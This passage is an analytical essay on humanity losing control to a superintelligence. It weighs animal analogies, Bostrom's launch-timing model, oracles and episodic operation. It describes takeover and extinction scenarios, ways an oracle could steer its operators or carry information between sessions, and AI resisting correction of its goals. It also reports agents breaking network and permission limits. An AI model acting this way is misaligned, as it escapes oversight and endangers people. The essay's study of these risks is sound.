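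A second defence is that people have little to lose, because they already live under institutions they do not control. No voter can direct a national economy. Chin and colleagues cite Lee's argument that people never had control, but reply that nobody has or needs absolute control. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without commanding each sheep. People now have similarly partial but real influence over institutions, because institutions consist of people and would stop working without them. People in a dictatorship would have less to lose than citizens of a democracy. But even a dictator needs guards who will obey him, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that limit on his power too.

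The most serious defence of giving up control is that better outcomes could make up for lost autonomy. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people can, so that people would do better by submitting to it. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot look after their own interests. Krook argues that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. He recalls that American slaveholders defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy, and that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

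Douglass showed that the slaveholders were wrong about the facts, but that doesn't settle what people should choose if submission really would make them happier, which is the case Krook needs to address. People do give up autonomy for better outcomes, as when a patient agrees to an operation and lets a surgeon make every decision while she is unconscious. Even Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets.

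But the patient chose the operation, it ends after a few hours, and she can complain about it afterwards. A court can end a conservatorship. Nobody could end a superintelligence's guardianship without its agreement, and the people who accepted that guardianship would also be choosing for their descendants.

People who let an AI decide for them might also lose the ability to tell whether they had chosen well. Chin and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors who regularly used AI to find growths in the bowel became worse at finding them. If the same happened with decisions about work, money and government, people would have to ask the AI whether its decisions were still good for them. Handing decisions to an AI is much easier to defend as long as people can take them back, which requires keeping the skills to make them.

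## The comparison between humans and battery-farmed chickens

A hen can't reverse any decision a farmer makes about her. In June 2025, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken", according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). Time (2023) had already quoted him predicting that AI would get smarter than people and take over, and saying that anyone who wondered how that feels should ask a chicken.

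Hinton used the chicken to illustrate what it is like to live alongside something much cleverer. The interviewer had asked how a superintelligence might turn people against each other, and Hinton replied that it could get rid of people in so many ways that speculating was pointless. He said nobody could stop it if it wanted to, so researchers should work on making sure it never wanted to. Hinton did not mention cages or eggs, but battery hens make the comparison more exact, because people know what they want from a hen and what her life is like as a result.

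Other writers have used other animals, sometimes to make different points. Vinge used rabbits, robins and chimpanzees to discuss whether a superintelligent machine would be a human tool. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used gorillas, which are much stronger than people but now depend more on people than on themselves for their survival. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses ants to ask whether a much less intelligent species could give useful instructions to a more intelligent one. Of these examples, hens best show that a species can be numerous while its members live badly.

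### A battery hen's life

A battery cage is a small wire cage, one of thousands in a shed where the farmer controls the light, feed and air to get as many eggs as possible. A 1999 EU directive required "barren" cages to give each hen at least 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and banned them from 2012. It still allows "enriched" cages, which must have at least 750 square centimetres per hen, as well as a nest, perches and litter to scratch in.

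The United States has no federal minimum for space per caged hen. The United Egg Producers, a trade body, recommends 67 to 86 square inches (about 430 to 555 square centimetres). California and several other states have banned the sale of eggs from caged hens.

The red junglefowl, the chicken's main wild ancestor, lays roughly 10 to 15 eggs a year. A commercial hen lays about 300, because breeders have selected for laying over many generations and artificial light keeps her laying through the winter. Her output falls as she ages, and farmers usually send her to slaughter at about 18 months to two years old. She could otherwise live for six years or more.

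Hatcheries usually gas male chicks of the laying breeds or grind them up on the day they hatch, because males produce no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. By common estimates, hatcheries kill around seven billion a year, for a world flock of about eight billion laying hens. Germany banned the practice in 2022, and many hatcheries there now identify male embryos before they hatch.

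The Australian writer Monte Dwyer grew up on a poultry farm and thinks that battery hens are mostly happy. In *Happy as Larry. Either way, AI will feed the chooks*, a light-hearted reply to Hinton, Dwyer (2026) argues that only well-kept hens lay at the best rate, so farmers have an interest in looking after them. He also takes the noise of a big shed on a sunny morning as a sign of contentment, and thinks that hens can't miss a life they have never known.

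Farmers have reason to keep hens fed, warm and free of disease, and cages help prevent disease by keeping birds away from their droppings. But a farmer earns money from the whole shed, not from each hen. Suppose six hens share a cage of 3,300 square centimetres and lay 300 eggs each, for a total of 1,800. If the farmer adds a seventh hen and the crowding cuts laying to 280 eggs each, the cage produces 1,960. Every hen is worse off, but the farmer may still earn more after paying for the extra bird and her feed.

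Laying is also a poor measure of how a hen feels, because breeders have made laying hard to interrupt. Hens with broken breastbones often keep laying. In experiments, hens about to lay have pushed through heavily weighted doors to reach a nest, and a barren cage has no nest. Even a hen that has never seen a nest will look for one, which weakens Dwyer's point that hens know no different. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU, recommended keeping laying hens out of cages altogether.

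Dwyer adds that farmers kill the hens once they stop laying, and that Larry, who can't lay, doesn't survive. So even on Dwyer's account, hens are kept comfortable only while they are profitable.

### What the comparison can show

Written out as an argument, the comparison runs as follows:

1. People are so much more capable than hens that hens cannot stop them from doing what they want.
2. How hens live therefore depends on what people want. A hen's own interests count only if people care about them or profit from serving them.
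3. A superintelligence would be so much more capable than people that they could not stop it from doing what it wanted.
4. How people lived would therefore depend on what the superintelligence wanted.
5. It might want something that was bad for people.
6. So people might live badly and be unable to do anything about it.

The comparison with battery-farmed hens supports the step from claim 3 to claim 4 by showing how a large gap in capability can leave one party's welfare dependent on the other's purposes. It provides no evidence for claim 3, which a defender of the off switch would reject, or for claim 5, which concerns the goals of a machine that nobody has built.

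A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, contrary to a common assumption. Farmers don't hate hens, and the shoppers who buy the eggs may be fond of them, but hens are kept in cages because shoppers want cheap eggs. A superintelligence could also keep humanity in existence, and even increase its numbers, in conditions that people would hate, although people commonly assume that the danger is extinction. Chickens are the most numerous birds in the world, with more than twenty billion alive at any time, counting those that farmers raise for meat.

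The comparison can't predict what a superintelligence would want, because people want very different things from different animals:

| Animal | What people want from it | What usually happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Laying hens | Eggs | They live in large numbers, often in cages, until their laying declines |
| Male chicks of laying breeds | Nothing | Hatcheries kill them at once |
| Honeybees | Honey and pollination | Beekeepers house them and treat their diseases |
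| Gorillas | Little, but people want their forests | They lose habitat, though some people protect them |
| Ants | Nothing | People ignore them unless they get in the way |

Neither battery hens nor honeybees can stop people from doing as they like, but their lives have little else in common. A writer can make a forecast about AI alarming by comparing people to hens, or comforting by comparing them to honeybees. Choosing the animal involves guessing what the AI will want. Animal comparisons can therefore show that an outcome is possible and refute claims such as "a more intelligent being would be kinder", but they are nearly useless for estimating how likely a particular outcome is.

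### People design the AI

People are designing AI, whereas hens had no part in designing people or choosing their goals. If people can choose a superintelligence's goals, they can choose goals that are good for them. Conitzer accepts in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that this difference breaks his own comparison with ants. Hinton also takes it into account. He often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, and he told the podcast that this was a gut feeling based on the fact that people are still making the machines and are "pretty ingenious".

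How much this helps depends on how precisely developers can choose a model's goals. They shape those goals through training, which has something in common with breeding. Chicken breeders selected for eggs and got them, but they also unintentionally produced hens with fragile bones, because eggshells use up so much calcium. Developers who reward a model for being helpful may similarly get traits they did not ask for.

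Hinton himself compares AI to a tiger cub, which is charming but dangerous to keep unless its owner can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. People raising a tiger at least know what they are raising, but Hinton says nobody knows whether training can reliably remove an AI's wish to take over.

He also worries about which traits developers are selecting for. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* that he told a conference in New York in 2026 that competition between groups made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others. Companies are now competing to build the smartest possible AI, and he doubts that this will produce beings that are nice to people. He exaggerates when he says that nobody is putting much effort into making AI care about people, since the big companies employ researchers to work on how their models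 behave. But a company can lose customers if its model is less capable, and it is less obvious that it would lose them if its model cared less about humanity.

Conitzer asks what would happen if the design succeeded. He imagines that ants have somehow made people devoted to them, and writes short memoirs by these people. In the first, the people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, because ants can understand those tasks. They never study disease, so they don't know what to do when an infection destroys the colonies. In the second, they are free to act as they like but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They farm anteaters, release them beside the ants, and kill them, sometimes too late. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

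Tighter rules create other problems. In a later memoir, people study the fungus that is killing the ants, but they may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony and cannot develop a treatment. In the last memoir, people try to work out what ants would want if ants understood everything that people understand. A council debates whether ants would like to travel near the speed of light. The council is now making the decisions, and it is hard to see what the ants still control.

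Conitzer concludes that no version is completely satisfactory. He uses his memoirs to make a different point from the one Hinton makes with the chicken, because the people in the memoirs want to obey. People might lack meaningful control even over an obedient superintelligence, because such control requires enough understanding to choose well.

The memoirs assume that a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants, but Conitzer considers whether the gap might be smaller. An AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasoning with effort and still contribute to decisions. He doubts that progress would stop there, because human intelligence appeared only recently and is therefore unlikely to be close to a limit. He also sees no good reason to be confident that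 people could learn to understand everything important.

He finds it more realistic that an AI might be far ahead of people in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, and behind them in others. That would make the hen comparison less accurate, but people still wouldn't be safe, because an AI could do serious harm without surpassing them in everything.

### An AI may have no use for people

Farmers keep hens because hens are a cheap source of eggs. A superintelligence could probably find something more efficient than people for almost any job, so any human battery farm would be unlikely to last. But people wouldn't necessarily be better off. If someone invented a perfect and very cheap substitute for eggs, farmers would empty their cages and stop breeding hens. Hatcheries already commonly kill male chicks of egg-laying breeds because they have no use for them.

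In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) thinks that an AI would find people very useful. He imagines a moderately clever AI planning to make people its minions. It would have them build power stations and data centres, manufacture chips, mine rare minerals, carry microphones everywhere and give it control of their weapons, while they believed it was serving them. He observes that people already do all this cheaply.

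People do these things because they want what AI gives them, so Stock's joke proves less than it seems to. A farmer feeds his hens, cleans up after them and protects them from foxes. A hen might conclude that he was her servant, but whether she was right would depend on who could end the arrangement. At present, people could stop building data centres, and an AI couldn't make them continue.

Stock also describes how an AI that had grown tired of people might get rid of them. It would spend a century making itself part of everything, from transport and food to friendship, and then switch itself off everywhere without warning. Power, water and communications would stop. Stock guesses that 95% of people would die within months. The AI could then restart with its machines almost undamaged.

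He doesn't believe in such doomsday scenarios, and this one has a gap, since something would have to restore the power after everyone who maintained it had died. But it shows that people who depended completely on an AI would have as much to fear when it was off as when it was on. Hens in a modern shed are in the same position, as they can suffocate within hours if the ventilation fails on a hot day.

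In a more hopeful reply, the "parable of the bees", learned bees in 10,000 BC fear that humans will one day subjugate or exterminate them. The bees are right that they can't rule this out, but they overrate the danger, because humans turn out to need pollination and so have a reason to keep bees alive.

Those who argue this way add that species with conflicting interests often coexist. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, probably because the wolves catch more rodents there. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people pay no attention to plankton. A more capable AI could destroy people more easily, but it could also cooperate with them or avoid them more easily. On this view, greater capability alone does not make a catastrophe more likely.

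The parable is a good answer to anyone who thinks that hens prove disaster is certain, but it is less useful as a forecast. People and plankton coexist because they seldom compete for the same things, and animals have usually done badly when people wanted the land they lived on. Greater capability doesn't make every option easier to the same extent. Fighting gets easier for the stronger side as the weaker side loses its ability to hit back, but sharing land or energy still means giving some up. An AI could also hardly treat people the way people treat plankton while they were able to switch it off or build a rival.

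Stock gives one reason why an AI might lose very little by sharing with people. Machines work best somewhere cold and dry, so a superintelligence might prefer space, where energy is abundant, and leave the wet surface of the Earth to people. This might be true of a system that could already build and repair itself in space. Before then, it would need land, chips and electricity on Earth, which people also need.

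### People can reason and object

Unlike hens, people can make plans together and tell their keeper what they want, and an AI that had learned from human writing would understand them. People could offer it a bargain, or threaten to stop working while it still needed their work. These abilities would matter a great deal if AI were only somewhat more capable than people.

People's ability to organise would matter less if the gap between them and a superintelligence were large, and it has not always saved them from other people. In the 1530s a few hundred Spaniards captured the Inca emperor and went on to bring down an empire of millions, helped by an epidemic, a civil war and local allies. The Incas could reason and organise as well as the Spaniards, but the Spaniards had better weapons and exploited existing divisions. A superintelligence might have larger advantages over people, who are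 no less divided now.

Hens have gained from human protest: the EU banned barren cages after decades of campaigning by people who cared about animals. A weaker party can therefore benefit when some members of the stronger one take its side. If there were many superintelligent systems, some might defend people against others. But such allies decide for themselves how much to ask for. Most people who supported the hen campaigners went on eating eggs, and the campaigners won each caged hen an extra 200 square centimetres, a nest and a perch.

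People might also suffer more than hens do under the same treatment. If Dwyer's hens are content, it is partly because they can't imagine another life. People who lost control of their future would remember having had it. Their great-grandchildren might not, and might be easier to satisfy, but that would hardly make the loss good.

### A mother and her baby

Hinton answered his own chicken comparison a moment later in the same interview. He said that a mother is more intelligent than her baby, but the baby is in control because she can't bear to hear it cry. At a conference in Las Vegas that August, he urged developers to stop trying to dominate AI and instead give it something like maternal instincts. According to Fortune (2025), he called the mother and baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

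Hinton gives his fullest explanation in an interview by Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He says technology executives picture themselves as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant who does all the work while they take the credit. He thinks this is hopeless once the assistant is much cleverer than the boss, because she may wonder why she needs him. He wants people to accept that "we're the babies" and to build an AI that cares more about them than about itself.

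Such an AI might be able to rewrite its own code, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't remove its concern for people. Most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off, even if it made their lives easier, because they know the baby would suffer.

The baby isn't really the only example. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite with no brain, makes infected rats less afraid of cats, which helps it get into a cat's gut, where it reproduces. But parasites support Hinton's main idea that a less intelligent party can influence a more intelligent one through its motives, without outwitting it.

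It is less clear that the baby has control. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it can't choose where they live or what she does with her day. By Chin and colleagues' definition, it has very little control over its life, and the control it has depends on her wanting to respond. Hinton's proposal would therefore protect people from the hen's misery but leave them with much of its dependence. Sparrow's objection to being the pets of a kind master would still apply. Unlike pets, human babies grow up and stop needing their mothers, but Hinton doesn't explain how people would outgrow a superintelligence.

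When the podcast's host pointed out that not all mothers respond to their babies, Hinton agreed and said that bad things happen when they don't. A neglectful superintelligence could harm everyone, not just one family. Hinton proposes that other AI mothers restrain a rogue one, since he doubts that people could do it alone. This would require most of the AI mothers to turn out well. Maternal care still isn't reliable after millions of years of evolution and an enormous number of failures, and developers could not safely allow many failures with a superintelligence.

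If, as Hinton argues, an AI that cares about people would not rewrite its code to remove that motive, an AI that cares about something else might protect its motive just as firmly. Developers would therefore need to get the maternal instinct right before the system became able to resist correction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, rejects this whole view. He argues that researchers who build language models are making interactive fiction, not beings, and that a model can produce the words of someone who cares without experiencing anything. Marcus may well be right about present systems. But Deep Blue beat Kasparov without having feelings, so a machine wouldn't need them to be dangerous, and it might also be safe without them if it reliably acted as a caring mother would.

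Nobody knows how to build such a machine. According to Entrepreneur magazine, Hinton said in Las Vegas that he didn't know how to do it technically. When he repeated the comparison in October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) noted that researchers still had no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would put human safety first.

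## Controlling an AI by choosing when to switch it on

If nobody can yet make a superintelligence care about people, they could try to control when it runs. In the BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned this only in passing, while arguing that people should feel greatly humbled even if it worked, as they would if pigs or rats overtook them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot treats the remark as a joke with a fair amount of common sense in it.

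Turing did not explain which moments would be strategic. Cutting the power to a running machine works only if people notice the trouble in time and the machine can't stop them. They can avoid part of this difficulty by deciding beforehand when the machine will run, and there are three ways to do that:

- They could choose the date on which anyone first starts a superintelligence.
- They could refuse to start it until it meets set conditions, such as passing safety tests.
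- They could keep it off by default and run it only for short, bounded tasks, an arrangement known as episodic operation.

A government could combine a chosen start date, conditions for switching the machine on, and a limit to short tasks, but these methods have different weaknesses. A well-chosen date gives no protection after the machine has started. The conditions depend on tests that may be poor. Even if the machine runs only for short tasks, people still act on its results.

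### The first start

People have the most control over a superintelligence before it first runs. A stored model can't copy itself, hide its plans or talk anyone out of a decision, and its makers can study, change or delete it. They can reverse a decision to wait by starting the system later, but they may not be able to reverse a decision to start it.

In practice, it is hard to identify when a superintelligence is first switched on, because models already run during training and their abilities grow gradually. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during a training run. A developer who waits until release to decide whether to switch a system on could therefore be deciding months after it first ran, and nobody may know at the time which training run has produced the first superintelligence.

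Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people would get only one attempt. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. When a weak AI system goes wrong, its developers can see what happened, learn from it and try again.
2. At some point a system will be capable enough to kill everyone if it tries.
3. If that system has the wrong goals, nobody will survive to correct the mistake.
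4. So whatever methods developers have worked out on weaker systems must succeed the first time they use them on one that strong.

Yudkowsky had made the same argument in a Time article, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* quotes. He wrote that AI had taken sixty-odd years to reach its abilities at that time, and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces a remark that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. Even if developers approach the dangerous level in small steps, they still have to deal with a system that can kill them by relying on lessons from systems that could not.

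Yudkowsky (2026) compares this to a space probe in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. No technician could reach the Viking 1 lander once it was on Mars, but its engineers had planned for faults and could send it new software by radio. In 1982, after six years, they sent an update to help its ageing battery. The update overwrote data the lander needed to point its antenna at Earth. The engineers never regained contact, so they could no longer correct the lander.

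The probe was not trying to avoid correction, however. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one commenter defines a critical attempt as one that is likely to prevent further attempts. By this definition, starting a superintelligence is critical only if the superintelligence could stop people from switching it off and trying again. The claim that there is only one attempt therefore assumes that the off switch would fail, so it can't be used to prove this to someone who thinks the switch would work.

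Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* examines when the assumption would hold. It looks for the first point at which AI has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could kill or disempower everyone if it tried. From then on, people can no longer rely on AI being unable to do this, so they depend on it choosing not to. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever reaching that position, by keeping power spread widely and defences strong.

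Using superintelligences to check one another might not be enough. If nothing else can hold one in check, the whole group may be able to take over together. Keeping them from communicating would make it harder for them to cooperate, but they might not need to cooperate. During a war, for example, many systems could each see a chance to seize power and act on it separately. According to Carlsmith, there could be a first critical attempt for a group of systems even if there was never one for a single system.

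He also points out that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising where failure does less harm. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that they accept practice teaches something but doubt it would teach enough. This seems the right way to put the disagreement. Practice is less informative for AI than it was for the moon landing, since a weak system may behave well because it couldn't get away with anything else, in which case its behaviour reveals little about how a stronger one would behave.

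A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. This is a fair objection to near-certainty about the outcome. But even a modest chance that switching on an AI is irreversible gives a developer a strong reason to delay, provided that waiting does little harm.

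### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delaying superintelligence may lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cared about people might cure most of what kills them, including old age. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation but is also likely to die without it.

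In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which is about 0.07% a year and gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone at once, starting it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

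Launching at once and never launching are not the only options, since safety research may reduce the risk while people wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress:

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
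| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the starting risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die in that year, but they had only a 50% chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is well worth it. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, and those who die while waiting would have had a better chance of surviving the launch. The gain and the loss balance at a risk of about 19%, which takes 9.4 years to reach.

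The best delay is short when research is very fast, because the danger soon falls, and also when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best delay is long when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real.

Bostrom then allows the rate of safety progress to change over time. He expects safety research to go fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers could then study the real system rather than its weaker predecessors. He does not sharply separate AGI from superintelligence. For many of his settings, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment.

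In one scenario, Bostrom assumes for illustration that research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, after which the launch still has about a 10% chance of killing everyone. Most of the pauses he calculates last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed research slows down, so they are not independent evidence for a short pause.

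*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a later pause is better than an earlier one. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. Safety knowledge may also go out of date as AI advances. If half of its value survives each step up in capability, only an eighth survives three steps, which is a reason to do the research later. But delaying the pause leaves people with less protection against the earlier dangers, and a pause that leaves a very powerful system in existence is dangerous in itself. A late pause is therefore better only if the research gains outweigh both problems.

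Bostrom's simplest model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, waiting in the example above would remain worthwhile until the risk had fallen to roughly 6%, not 19%, though the death rate would rise gradually as the present population aged. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says it is "clear" in the copy on Bostrom's website, but only "plausible" in the forum copy, that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise people's life expectancy. "Plausible" is easier to defend.

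The model counts only people who are already alive. Someone who cares whether humanity has a future will consider extinction much worse than the model does, because a delay leads to some deaths in the present generation, while extinction kills everyone alive and prevents all later generations from existing. Bostrom sets this question aside and does not claim that his calculations settle policy. These caveats did not satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65.

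Yudkowsky and Bostrom could be closer on the length of a delay than they appear. If the starting risk is 99% and research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's simple model gives a wait of 35.5 years, which is close to Yudkowsky's estimate of how long safety would take. The risk after that wait would still be about 69%, but the model favours launching because a 31% chance of living for 1,400 years is worth more life-years than a certainty of living for 40. Few people who care about later generations would accept launching at that risk, even if they agreed with all the numbers.

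### Starting only when conditions are met

Because a fixed launch date ignores what people learn while they wait, Bostrom also models a rule under which decision-makers launch or hold back according to test results. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its current chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk passes only 20% of its tests, so its danger soon becomes obvious. It would take many tests to distinguish a 20% risk from a 10% risk, because those systems pass 80% and 90% of the time.

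In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The earlier launch is still worthwhile in the model because people gain enough from it to make up for the extra danger. But a launch that depends on tests is not necessarily safer than one on a fixed date.

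Companies already hold systems back. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, after its agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra*. A month later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do in internal tests.

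Both decisions slowed OpenAI down in a fierce competition, so competition doesn't make every delay impossible. But they took effect at different stages. Delaying a training run keeps a more capable model from existing in the meantime. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model had already been running inside the company, where it could misbehave and a thief could have copied it. If the danger is that a superintelligence might escape its makers, the condition has to apply before training, or at least before the model becomes capable enough to escape.

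In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear operators have long had to make such cases, and the practice puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Safety cases are harder to apply to AI training, because a developer would have to argue about a system that doesn't exist yet and may have unexpected abilities. The developer could more easily show that it would notice dangerous abilities during training and stop in time.

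A condition is useful only if the people applying it can tell whether it holds. A contributor to the discussion of *Irretrievability* gives the example of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. Engineers had worked out on paper how a reactor of that type could explode, and the manuals strictly forbade operators to let it get close to those circumstances. But a computer in a separate building had to calculate how close the reactor was, and the control panel did not display that number, so the operators could break a sound rule without knowing it.

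It also matters who decides whether a system has passed. OpenAI set the conditions for its own delays and judged when it had met them, and this did not change after it called for safety cases. In late September it stopped other training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 29 September OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A company that can waive its own conditions may do so when a rival gets ahead.

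### Running it only for short tasks

Episodic operation would continue to limit a superintelligence after its first start. Its best-known form is the oracle, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). An oracle is an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. A session might go as follows:

1. Operators load a saved version of the system, with no memory of earlier sessions, onto a computer that has no outside connection.
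2. They give it one question and a fixed amount of computing.
3. It returns an answer as text and stops.
4. They erase everything except the answer.
5. People check the answer before deciding whether to act on it.

Keeping an AI off except when its operators choose to run it takes away several things it would need to gain power. While it is off, it can't earn money, copy itself or send instructions to other machines. It can't use what it learned about an operator on Monday to influence her on Tuesday. It also can't adjust a plan in response to events, as it could if it ran for months. The operators don't have to overpower a running machine to stop it, because it stops by default and runs again only if they start it.

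Operators have to limit how much computing the AI does in a session, rather than how long the session lasts. In a session of a few seconds, Vinge's million-times-faster mind could do the equivalent of weeks of human thinking about their question.

Short runs alone do little to restrain a system. Current AI agents already work in short runs, and one that restarts every minute and continues from its saved notes can pursue a goal for a year. Episodic operation therefore restrains a system only if everything that would carry over is erased and a person decides whether to start another session. Even then, the system might pass information to a later session through its answer, if people save the answer and feed it back in.

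These restrictions also make the system less useful. An oracle can suggest how to repair a power grid but can't run one, and it can't defend a network against attacks that come when nobody is using it. A company whose AI starts afresh with every question would get less from it than a rival whose AI had worked on the same project for months. Its managers would be under pressure to allow longer sessions, then saved notes, then an internet connection. Each step could be sensible, but together they could turn the oracle into an ordinary agent.

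The main objection would remain even if they resisted that pressure. People ask questions in order to act on the answers, so a useful answer affects the world through whoever acts on it. Suppose a government asks how to end a recession, and three policies would work. If the oracle describes only one of them, the government will probably adopt it, and the oracle will have helped choose a country's economic policy without saying anything false. Officials who understood economics as well as the oracle did could find the other two policies themselves, but they would hardly need the oracle.

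Operators can reduce this influence by narrowing what they ask for. A yes-or-no answer can steer them towards only two outcomes, whereas a page of text could contain almost anything. The influence still grows as they ask more questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers allow more than a million combinations. Operators can also accept only answers that people can verify without trusting the source. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, no matter how clever the proof's author was. That would make an oracle fairly safe for some of mathematics, but no such check exists for advice on how to run an economy or whether to go to war.

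Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. That seems right, and the danger depends largely on how its users behave. Short sessions protect people who treat the answers as suggestions and can judge them, but give much less protection to people who routinely do whatever the oracle recommends, even though it is off for most of the day.

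### Who makes the choice

All three proposals describe "people" deciding when to switch a superintelligence on, as though one group controlled a single switch. But Bostrom admits that nobody has full control over when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, as quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet".

Suppose that six developers can each build a superintelligence and that each has an independent 5% chance of starting one in a given year. The chance that none does is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Over ten years, that chance rises to about 95%. If one developer gives up altogether, the yearly chance only falls to about 23%.

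Real developers do not act independently. If they were all waiting for the same breakthrough, they would tend to start in the same year, and the chance that at least one starts in any given year would be below 26%. If each hurried whenever a rival seemed close, the chance would be higher. In either case, a developer can only refuse to switch on its own machine.

The least cautious developer also tends to set the launch date for everyone. If safety research is steadily reducing the risk, and five of six developers would launch only once it was below 1% while the sixth would accept 20%, the launch will happen at 20%. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk. Similarly, Bostrom calculates that people who are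 old or ill have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and well. An ageing head of a company or state could therefore choose a launch date that is reasonable for himself but terrible for a child.

Developers may also hurry because they expect whoever builds superintelligence first to overpower everyone else. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, the winner would use superintelligence to improve AI still faster, so that even a small lead became impossible to close. The winner could then develop weapons that neutralised every rival's defences and could stop all other AI programmes by force.

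The doctrine assumes that the winner could control what it had built. If it couldn't, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a government would gain nothing by coming first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between states on this basis. In the model, a state's own best response is to pause, even if it doesn't trust its rival, when the risk of catastrophe is above a certain level. That level depends partly on how far ahead or behind the state is.

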